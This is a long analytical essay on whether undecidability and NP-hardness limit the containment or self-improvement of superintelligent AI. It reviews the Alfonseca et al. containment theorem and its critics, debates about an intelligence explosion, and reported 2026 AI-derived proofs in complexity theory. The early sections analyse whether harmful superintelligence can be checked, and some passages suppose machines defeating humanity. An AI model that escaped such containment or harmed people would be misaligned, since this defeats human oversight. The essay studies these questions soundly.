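Undecidability is a more serious problem for people who want to check a machine than for the machine itself. A mixed group of computer scientists made the best-known version of this argument. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, asked whether a program could decide in advance if a superintelligence would hurt anyone. Their proof has four steps:

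1. Suppose there is a program called Harm that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out some definite harmful action.
3. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I, because it never reaches the harmful action if T runs forever.
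4. Using Harm to check HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops on I. This would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that there is no such number. To determine whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, the detector would have to work out whether the conjecture is true.

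The proof is correct, and CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, pointed out that its core goes back to Rice. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues had to assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Checking the machine would then mean checking every program.

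Their definition of containment is also very demanding. A control strategy has to block a program whenever there is reason to predict harm and allow it otherwise. A cautious checker could instead approve a program only if it found a proof of safety within an hour, and reject everything else. This checker would always finish, and if its assumptions about the world were right, it would never approve a harmful program. The theorem implies only that it would sometimes reject harmless ones. It might reject every useful AI, which would make it useless, but that is a different problem from being unable to prevent harm.

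The published paper makes a weaker claim than the preprint did. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version limits this claim to "total containment" and adds that, in the best case, people would have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. The Max Planck Society's public announcement, titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, was much less careful. According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca compared the problem to controlling a human being in all circumstances and said the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise" if human-level AI never arrived.

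The theorem doesn't make a machine any less capable. A program can be extremely good at research or persuasion even if nobody can prove what it will do next. The theorem therefore doesn't count against premises 1 to 3, and if it matters at all, it makes premise 4 more worrying.

### Programs designed to be checked

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepted the theorem but denied that it made safety work pointless. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, for example, is easy to predict. CSER's researchers compared the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Other researchers have proved that an entire operating system meets its specification. Engineers could also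 design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and CSER saw no reason why a machine would need to run them to surpass people at everything they routinely do.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argued that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. It has been useful for scheduling trains, but they thought a machine that helped with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They may be right about the practical difficulty, but the theorem doesn't establish it. A program isn't unpredictable just because its language can express any computation, just as a person isn't unpredictable just because they can run any program with pencil and paper.

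Later work on an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues supports CSER. To show how hard containment would be, they pointed to the five-state busy beaver problem, where about 40 small machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case and produced a computer-checked proof that the record of 47,176,870 steps was the maximum. The general problem remains undecidable, but the collaboration solved this instance by studying individual machines.

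Fox found a separate gap in the group's claim that people might be unable to tell when superintelligence had arrived. The group had used Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide whether a machine is intelligent. But the theorem applies only to properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs alone, and Fox thought intelligence also depended on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers had been the same. If intelligence does depend on speed, Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable. Fox's argument doesn't show that it is decidable either, because some properties the theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable.

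A time limit also makes the question of harm decidable. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do harm, but simulating a program's first million steps on a given input shows whether it does harm in those steps. The halting problem for real computers is also decidable in principle, because their memory is finite. If a machine with m bits of memory and no outside input runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. But even for a thousand bytes of memory, 2ᵐ is about 10²⁴⁰⁸, so the real obstacle for an inspector is computing time rather than undecidability.

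### Systems that nobody designed to be checked

CSER's reply works best for programs written with verification in mind. It is weaker for neural networks. In a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow observed that people can mostly study these networks only through their inputs and outputs. He likened them in this respect to Turing machines, for which Rice's theorem rules out any general method of telling what they compute.

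The difference comes from how developers make these systems. A programmer who writes a sorting routine has a reason for each line, and a verifier can turn those reasons into a proof. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well on its training data, but it doesn't produce a reason for each number. Someone who wanted to prove that the network was safe would first have to discover how it worked. CSER's researchers recommended writing code that was easier to verify, but most of a trained network's behaviour comes from the numbers set in training rather than from its code.

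Even so, Rice's theorem does not explain why neural networks are hard to check. A standard network does a fixed number of calculations for each piece of output, so it always finishes, and a tester could in principle try every input of a given length. However, just 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. If developers let the network run without a time limit, keep notes, and write and execute its own programs, it becomes much more like the general-purpose machine that Alfonseca and colleagues assumed. Developers of AI agents have done this because it makes the agents more useful. They could still limit which programs an agent runs and for how long, but this would make the agent less useful as well as easier to predict.

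Verifiers also need a precise definition of harm. The 2021 proof avoids this by treating harm as a single labelled instruction, which real systems don't have. The same email might be helpful or disastrous depending on who reads it, and a proof about the network's calculations would not show which. CSER's researchers acknowledged that complex programs could have unintended consequences even when computability theory did not rule out predicting them, and they considered this a major potential source of risk.

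## Does NP-hardness stop a machine from improving itself?

Another objection to superintelligence concerns how long computations take, which computability theory does not address. A machine that redesigned itself would have to decide where to place billions of components on a chip and how to wire them together, choose which of a program's values should share the processor's few fastest memory slots, and schedule work across thousands of processors. To find better materials, it would have to predict how molecules behave. Layout, memory allocation and scheduling are all NP-hard in their general forms, and so is protein folding in the simplified models that theorists have analysed. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves any of these problems exactly in every case. Each improvement might then take so much longer than the last that progress would almost stop, however clever the machine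 had become.

P ≠ NP would guarantee only that the computation required grows faster than any polynomial, which is weaker than the exponential growth that people who make this objection usually assume.

### What a billionfold speed-up buys

A computer that runs a billion steps a second can complete 10¹⁵ steps in about twelve days. A successor a billion times faster would complete 10²⁴ steps in the same time. The largest problem each can solve in that time depends on the algorithm.

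| Steps needed for size n | Largest n for the old computer | Largest n for the new computer |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 49 | 79 |
| 1.01ⁿ | 3,471 | 5,553 |
| n³ | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

The whole improvement lets the 2ⁿ algorithm handle 30 more variables. A further billionfold speed-up would add only about 30 more, whereas it would multiply the size of the largest problem the n³ algorithm can solve by 1,000. This difference is the best argument for the objection.

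Exponential running times vary widely. An algorithm that takes 1.01ⁿ steps is exponential, but at an input size of n = 1,000 it needs about 21,000 steps, while an n³ algorithm needs a billion. Knowing that a problem takes exponential time doesn't show the input size at which it becomes infeasible.

### Who made the objection

Most of the people who made this objection were not theoretical computer scientists. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum closely associated with Yudkowsky, raised it several times. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam made a better-known version of it in two guest posts on the novelist Charles Stross's blog. The novelist William Hertling disagreed with Naam in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), and thought the question depended on a series of probabilities that nobody knew precisely.

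Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, argued that simulating molecules was still hard even though computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s. Exact simulation was hopeless for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest and least accurate approximations needed about N² steps. He supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N also took work proportional to N². An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only another 19%, and the gains would eventually add up to one further doubling.

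Suppose that building an AI of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and that every generation has the same time and hardware. If a human team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, it can do 4 units of work. An AI of intelligence N can then do 4N units, so progress stops when N² = 4N, at N = 4. This limit has nothing to do with NP-hardness, because N² is a polynomial. If the work required is 2ᴺ instead, progress also stops at N = 4, where 2ᴺ = 4N. The two limits differ only when the machine gets more resources. With a thousand times as much computing in each generation, the first rises to 4,000 and the second to only about 16.

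Nobody has shown that either formula describes AI research. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) asked whether designing machines might be like chess, where exponential improvements in the machine produce only linear improvements in its play. The post called this a question in computational complexity theory and said nobody could know the answer for sure. The NP-hardness of chip layout does not answer the question, since layout is only one part of the work.

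In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave six arguments against a runaway increase in machine intelligence. One was that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". He conceded that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, while AI often relies on heuristics, methods that usually work but come with no guarantee. But he argued that heuristics have limits too, so even a superhuman intelligence would fail at some classes of problems. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied that he had published similar arguments a year before Walsh and still leaned towards expecting a singularity.

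### Typical problems and approximate answers

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that computational complexity limits AI to small effects only if several assumptions hold, each of which Gwern considered questionable or false. Most important tasks must be computationally hard, and hard tasks must be solvable only at small sizes. The best agent must be able to handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gain only slightly greater rewards from doing so, and those greater rewards must make little difference in the long run.

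The best-supported reply is that typical problems are often much easier than the worst ones. Gwern cites a program by the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen that turned a satellite-scheduling task into a formula with nearly 20 million variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds, without ever having to undo a guess. By comparison, the table suggests that a 2ⁿ search becomes hopeless at about 50 variables. Other researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 points, a problem that came from making a computer chip at Bell Labs, without checking each of the more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible routes.

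Many theorists accept this reply. Kenneth Regan, a complexity theorist, wrote in *our thoughts on pnp* (2020), on GLL, the blog he shares with Richard Lipton, that most instances of NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are in NP) are easy. Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, called NP-completeness "a starting point to try other approaches". Practitioners are more divided. Aaronson said in *NP-complete Problems and Physics* that for every practical person who found it obvious that P ≠ NP "in real life", he met another who found the opposite equally obvious.

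Whether typical cases are easy has to be checked for each kind of problem. SAT solvers do well on highly structured formulas from engineering, but they have traditionally struggled with random 3-SAT formulas that have about 4.3 clauses per variable, even with fewer than a thousand variables. Cryptographers deliberately create problems that are hard in nearly every case. In a 2021 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow called this combination "Optiland", a seemingly impossible world where people can solve many of the toughest NP-complete problems in practice but cryptography remains secure.

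Chip design shows that NP-hardness need not prevent exponential improvement. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, although layout is NP-hard. Naam used Intel as evidence against an intelligence explosion, since the company used its own processors to design better ones without any sudden takeoff. The example may show that this kind of feedback does not always cause an explosion.

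Approximate answers are also often good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A chip whose wires are slightly longer than necessary still works. An engineer can often test a design before using it, which addresses Naam's worry that an approximation might give a self-improving AI a wrong answer. Checking that a chip layout meets its specification is much easier than proving that no better layout exists.

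Walsh was nevertheless right that some problems are hard even to approximate. If each clause in a 3-SAT formula contains three different variables, choosing their values at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. In the late 1990s, Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction for every satisfiable formula is NP-hard. By contrast, polynomial-time methods can find a tour of points on a flat map that is within any fixed percentage of the shortest length. Håstad's theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the formulas engineers use in practice are hard to approximate.

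Good approximations also limit what a superintelligence could gain. If existing methods already find tours within 0.05% of the shortest length, a superintelligence can't shorten them by more than that. It could gain more on tasks where current methods may be far from the best possible, such as designing learning algorithms.

Machine learning is an example of progress on an NP-hard problem. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a three-node neural network can fit a given set of examples. Developers now train networks with around a trillion adjustable numbers. They have no guarantee of finding the best settings, but a network can work well without them.

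### Hardness applies to people too

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, drew a different conclusion from complexity theory. He thought some mathematical problems would always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who worked on them "need never fear for lack of work". He then named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes. Gwern pointed out that these games are hard in the same sense, and that machines had already surpassed people at both. AI systems have since made large advances in mathematics too.

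Aaronson's general reply, which Gwern quotes, was that P ≠ NP would limit every classical digital computer, and plausibly human brains as well, so it "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". He argued that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than the ones people got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. He added that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

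This is a good answer to Myhrvold, because nobody has shown that human brains can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. It is a weaker answer to Naam, who was comparing each machine with its successor, not with people. Even if humans face the same difficulties, each improvement to a machine might still take more work than the last. But this slowdown could begin only after machines had far surpassed people.

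### Small advantages and different problems

Even small improvements can matter in a competition. Gwern gives the example of a delivery company whose profit margin is only a few percent of revenue, so removing the last 1 or 2% of inefficiency from its routes gives it a major advantage over its rivals. Small advantages can also accumulate. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game has about an 84% chance of winning most games in a 101-game match, and about a 99.9% chance in a 1,001-game match.

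Gwern finds a similar pattern among animals. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as intelligent. People have about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but together they were enough for humans to take over the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, and people also benefit from language and accumulated culture, but the example shows that diminishing returns can still have enormous consequences.

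This reply is less general than the others. The match calculation assumes many separate games and an opponent who never improves. In a single contest, luck matters more, and weaker rivals may copy the leader or combine against it. Complexity theory can't show how often real conflicts resemble a 1,001-game match.

A machine can also avoid a hard problem by changing it. Gwern describes warehouses where the owners paint lines or put barcodes on the floor so that robots can always locate themselves and need not navigate as well as people do. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem, can be changed in a similar way. An engineer who wants a protein with a certain function doesn't have to predict how every possible protein folds, and can choose one whose shape is easy to predict. Natural proteins are also a special group, because evolution favours molecules that fold reliably. In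 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict many of their structures accurately without simulating every atom.

An agent can't always choose an easier problem, especially when an opponent has chosen a hard one. Someone trying to read an encrypted message can't ask the sender to use a weaker code, but may be able to steal the key. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has got around encryption, such as tapping cables and putting bugs in computers it intercepted in the mail. None of these required a fast algorithm for the underlying mathematical problem.

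### Is learning from people intractable?

Theorists contributed to one version of the hardness objection. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove that creating human-like AI by machine learning is infeasible. Most of them were cognitive scientists, but Antonina Kolokolova is a complexity theorist and Ronald de Haan works on logic and computation. They concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades would be a "decoy", not anything like a human mind.

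Van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect unlimited, perfectly accurate examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, to find a program no longer than some limit K. If there are |B| possible behaviours and |Bₛ| of them are human-like in situation s, random guessing succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Her program only has to beat this by at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the length of a situation's description. Her method may sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than a fraction of this form. The researchers gave her these advantages so that the real task would, in their view, be at least as hard as hers.

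The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A program receives example inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Van Rooij and colleagues took the hardness of this problem from Shuichi Hirahara (2022). His *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard under randomised reductions, which use random choices to translate one problem into another.

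If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than chance, she would know that the labels were predictable. If repeated attempts all failed, she could conclude that the labels probably were not predictable. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most theorists think is impossible.

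Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this argument. The informal version is about learning from human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on examples from any source a computer can sample efficiently, including sources unrelated to people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on labels produced by a secret code.

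Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, observed that the same proof would rule out any program feasibly learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. It would even rule out learning whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed average level. He compared the mistake to calling a particular logical formula intractable because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm can solve the formula if each of its clauses has only two variables.

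The idealised conditions don't repair the proof. Perfect data and a low standard of success make Dr Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but her method must also work on every source of data, which makes the task harder. Without knowing which effect is larger, nobody can treat the difficulty of her task as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

Defenders of the theorem could argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour includes patterns that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy doubted that people could do this without pencil and paper. If the data include their written working, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out the secret key used to encrypt a message, no learner could predict the encrypted text, but this would have little bearing on whether AI can learn to reason or speak. He also thought any successful proof would have to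 allow for inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make a learning method better at finding some patterns than others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit natural images.

He showed only that the theorem leaves open whether human-like AI is feasible. Even a correct version of the theorem would have limited relevance to superintelligence, because a machine doesn't have to behave like a person to be better at a task. Chess programs, for example, beat people by making moves that people would not.

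Fortnow (2026) gave a better account of how hardness affects learning in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* He argued that learning systems can model complicated behaviour because they don't have to be completely accurate. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so it can treat anything too complex for it to work out as random. Fortnow illustrated this with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short secret seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from a random one. He proved that if an efficient model fits the generator's output at least as well as random guessing does, its predictions must be almost exactly random. Such a model misses the rule that produces the string, but no efficient model could do noticeably better.

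Fortnow still sees limits to learning. Suppose the training data consist of messages and their encrypted versions, all made with the same key. The best possible model would contain the key and could decrypt new messages, so a learning method that always found the best model would break the code. He regards the success of real learning systems despite this general limit as one of the remaining puzzles.

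### Where the limit might be

If P ≠ NP, neither a superintelligence nor its successors could find exact solutions to every large scheduling or layout problem in polynomial time. If modern cryptography is secure, a superintelligence also could not read every encrypted message just by being more intelligent. These are real restrictions, but a machine could be much better than people at AI research without overcoming either.

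A critic who claims that NP-hardness limits AI would need to show that further progress requires solving hard instances accurately, and that heuristics, better hardware and a change of problem cannot help enough. Gwern adds that the critic would also have to connect performance on particular tasks with its economic, military or social effects. Neither Naam nor Walsh did this. Walsh argued separately that intelligence may have a limit, and wrote that there was no reason to think either that humans were close to it or that it must be far above them.

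## How reliable are the hardness conjectures behind the objection?

The NP-hardness objection assumes that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Almost every claim that a natural problem is hard depends on a similar unproved assumption. A theorist can show that a problem is easy by finding one fast algorithm, but showing that it is hard means ruling out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. No known technique can do that for most natural problems. Theorists instead prove links between problems. They show, for example, that a fast algorithm for scheduling would yield a fast one for 3-SAT, and then assume that 3-SAT has none.

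Much of the evidence for these conjectures is that many able people have looked for fast algorithms and failed. This is a reasonable basis for predicting what people will achieve in the next few years, but a weaker one for predicting what a machine much better at mathematics could achieve, and the objection depends on the second prediction.

### Vardi and Fortnow in 2016

In 2016 Vardi, the magazine editor who had forecast rapid automation, published a letter warning of the "moral hazard" of complexity-theoretic assumptions. Fortnow replied in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He conceded that some of the assumptions were strong and that nobody could be certain of them. But he thought computer scientists would "not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future", so the assumptions still pointed to extreme hardness. Fortnow wrote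 that he and Vardi mostly agreed, because Vardi's main complaint was about press reports that oversold theoretical results.

Fortnow gave two examples of problems that looked hard under the assumptions. One was edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into another. The usual method takes about n² steps for texts of length n, and theorists had proved that no method can be much faster if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The other was vertex cover, which asks for the fewest points in a network that together touch every link. A simple method never picks more than twice as many points as necessary. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably better ratio unless P = NP.

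In October 2026, AI systems disproved the first conjecture and proved the second. Fortnow's forecast had held for ten years, but the assumptions were poor predictors of which results would last.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on some formulas with n variables. The strong version holds that as formulas are allowed longer clauses, the time required gets arbitrarily close to the 2ⁿ steps of trying every setting of the variables.

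The history of 3-SAT algorithms made ETH plausible. An algorithm from 1985 took about 1.62ⁿ steps, and later ones brought this down to about 1.31ⁿ, but all of them were still exponential. But ETH implies little about how long it takes to solve formulas of practical size, because the constant c in its exponent could be very small.

OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices. The exponent in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so no constant c can satisfy ETH. The algorithm also counts all the satisfying settings, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens of text with no human input.

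Both companies formalised their proofs in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. William Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, explained in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) that someone may still translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the program verifies the wrong statement. The Austrian computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement for this problem in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly slower algorithm that still refutes ETH.

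A proof that a computer can check may still be very hard for people to follow. OpenAI asked the MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand its result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication.

### How the new algorithms work

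The clearest account of Anthropic's method is by Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It converts the formula into a network of K nodes, in which every node is connected to every other. Each connection carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its connections.
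2. The number of satisfying settings can now be found from a large sum. For each choice of strings, multiply the numbers from all the nodes, then add up these products over all choices.
3. Calculating the sum directly would mean trying every string on every connection. The algorithm instead takes the tests that make two nodes agree on the string between them, and rewrites groups of these tests as sums of positive and negative terms. The total stays exactly the same, but each term can be calculated in its own, cheaper order.
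4. It merges groups of nodes into single nodes and applies the same method to the smaller network.

Each additional level of this process squares K, the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, and multiplies the exponent of its running time, measured per bit, by about 1/√2. After j levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2ʲ, but the exponent has shrunk by a factor of only about √(2ʲ). The saving therefore grows extremely slowly, roughly as the square root of log K.

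For general 3-SAT, the resulting exponent is at most a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent at n = 65,536 would be exactly n, no better than trying every setting of the variables. It would fall to half of n only at n = 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables.

OpenAI's algorithm has a bound of the same form but uses a different method. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the consultant John D. Cook (2026) quotes a simplified version by Shiva Kintali. It begins with sparsification, which replaces a formula with a collection of formulas that have relatively few clauses. It then limits how often each variable occurs and applies two algebraic techniques, spectral replacement and rational interpolation.

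### Exhaustive search on every real input

Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the paper's algorithm does anything cleverer than try every setting of the variables. The faster of its two versions only does exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The slower version only does exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than about 2 to the power of ten billion variables.

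Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Majdoddin estimated that for general 3-SAT, its proven bound beats those of the best earlier algorithms only at about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. With several improvements, he reduced the exponent to 8.6 billion. He also argued that better constants could not make the algorithm practical, because no algorithm built from the same kind of recursion would gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

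Engineers therefore still use the same SAT solvers as before. Most of these rely on conflict-driven clause learning, a method that records why each attempt failed to avoid repeating the mistake. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm would ever beat clause learning.

These calculations weaken any claim that the refutation of ETH brought an intelligence explosion closer by making chip design or scheduling easier. They also weaken the original objection, because if disproving exponential hardness makes no difference to any formula that fits in a computer, proving it might have made no difference either.

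### Which hardness results survived

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch reported that Anthropic had refuted two well-known conjectures about problems in P, as well as ETH. The first problem, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could do substantially better than n² steps, but Anthropic's takes about n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring constant factors. The second problem, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Anthropic lowered the exponent for that problem from 3 to 2.9995.

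Hundreds of papers had used ETH to show that other problems were hard. When a conjecture fails, theorems that assume it remain valid but no longer establish anything about the problems, which may still be hard. *WIRED* declared decades of research "irrelevant", but Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) disagreed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They proposed returning to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 conjecture. One equivalent form of it states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't violate this, because n/√(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. Brunner and colleagues showed that many results based on ETH still hold under this conjecture, with slightly weaker exponents.

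Someone who believes that NP-hardness limits self-improvement could therefore replace ETH with the older conjecture and lose very little. When n is 1,000, n^0.99 is about 933, and 2⁹³³ steps are as infeasible as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But the evidence for the replacement is much like the evidence for ETH. Gasarch made a similar point when he suggested a new conjecture that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" a slightly faster algorithm.

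Some conclusions drawn from ETH were wrong. Cluster Editing asks for the smallest number of links, k, to add to or remove from a network to split it into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Researchers had used ETH to rule out algorithms running in subexponential time in k. Within weeks of ETH's refutation, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) presented one.

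The new 3-SAT bound did not give faster algorithms for other problems. Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best algorithm for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of n cities) still takes about 2ⁿ steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the new bound to help. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several problems whose solutions must form a connected network. A natural translation of these problems needs about n × log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent larger than n, so the resulting algorithm is slower than checking every possible set of points.

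### The Unique Games Conjecture

Three weeks before refuting ETH, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard even to approximate. Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that the proof was formalised in Lean.

A unique game is a set of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable in a pair determines the value of the other. One such constraint is that x must be three hours later than y on a twelve-hour clock. If all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find by picking a value for one variable, following the constraints from there, and starting again with another value if they conflict.

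The problem becomes much harder if a few constraints have to fail. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that if each variable has enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish a game in which 99% of the constraints can be satisfied at once from one in which at most 1% can. The conjecture also covers percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

Aaronson (2026) explained in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming. One example is Max Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A 1995 algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. It now follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage on every network unless P = NP. For Max Cut and related problems, OpenAI's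 release also contained proofs that do not rely on the conjecture.

Years before the proof, a commenter on LessWrong thought the Unique Games Conjecture would weaken two of the usual replies to the NP-hardness objection. The first reply was that exponential algorithms might be fast enough at practical sizes, and the second, which the commenter thought would be weakened more, was that approximate answers might be good enough. For vertex cover, earlier theorems had ruled out only guarantees better than about 1.3 times the smallest possible number of points, and the conjecture would raise this limit to 2. If so many approximations were this hard, the commenter argued, an AI would find it difficult to optimise its own design, and complexity theory would offer some protection against an intelligence explosion. The commenter still worried that an early AI with access to a quantum computer might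 get around these limits.

The proof supplies the premise this argument lacked, but that premise is not enough. Hardness of approximation still depends on P ≠ NP and, like Håstad's theorem, concerns only the worst inputs. The proof also doesn't show that unique games take exponential time. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer published a subexponential algorithm for them, which remains valid now that the conjecture is a theorem.

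### A lower bound without a condition

The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, by contrast, do not assume that any other problem is hard. They concern the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, which have almost the same formula. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, too, the only difference is that some terms in the determinant have minus signs. If each row stands for a worker and each column for a job, and an entry is 1 when that worker can do that job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

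The determinant's minus signs allow methods that compute it in about n³ steps or fewer, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. Aaronson reported that Anthropic had proved that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) of them, where Ω means "at least some constant times", and that OpenAI's proof gave an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3.

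The bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it does so very slowly. If the constant were 1 and the exponential and logarithm were both base 2, the bound for a matrix with 256 rows would be only n², the number of entries in the matrix. It would reach n³ at about 134 million rows. The proof shows that the permanent is hard in the theorist's sense, but it does not show that any permanent anyone wants to compute is infeasible.

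It also does not carry over to ordinary programs, which can examine individual bits as well as add and multiply. Fortnow gave an example of the difference in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Deciding whether a simple logical circuit can ever output "true" is NP-complete. The comparable question for an algebraic circuit is whether it computes anything other than zero, and a program can answer that quickly, with high probability, by trying random numbers. The Oxford computer scientist Varun Kanade also thought that P versus NP would need new methods, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

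### Confidence in P ≠ NP

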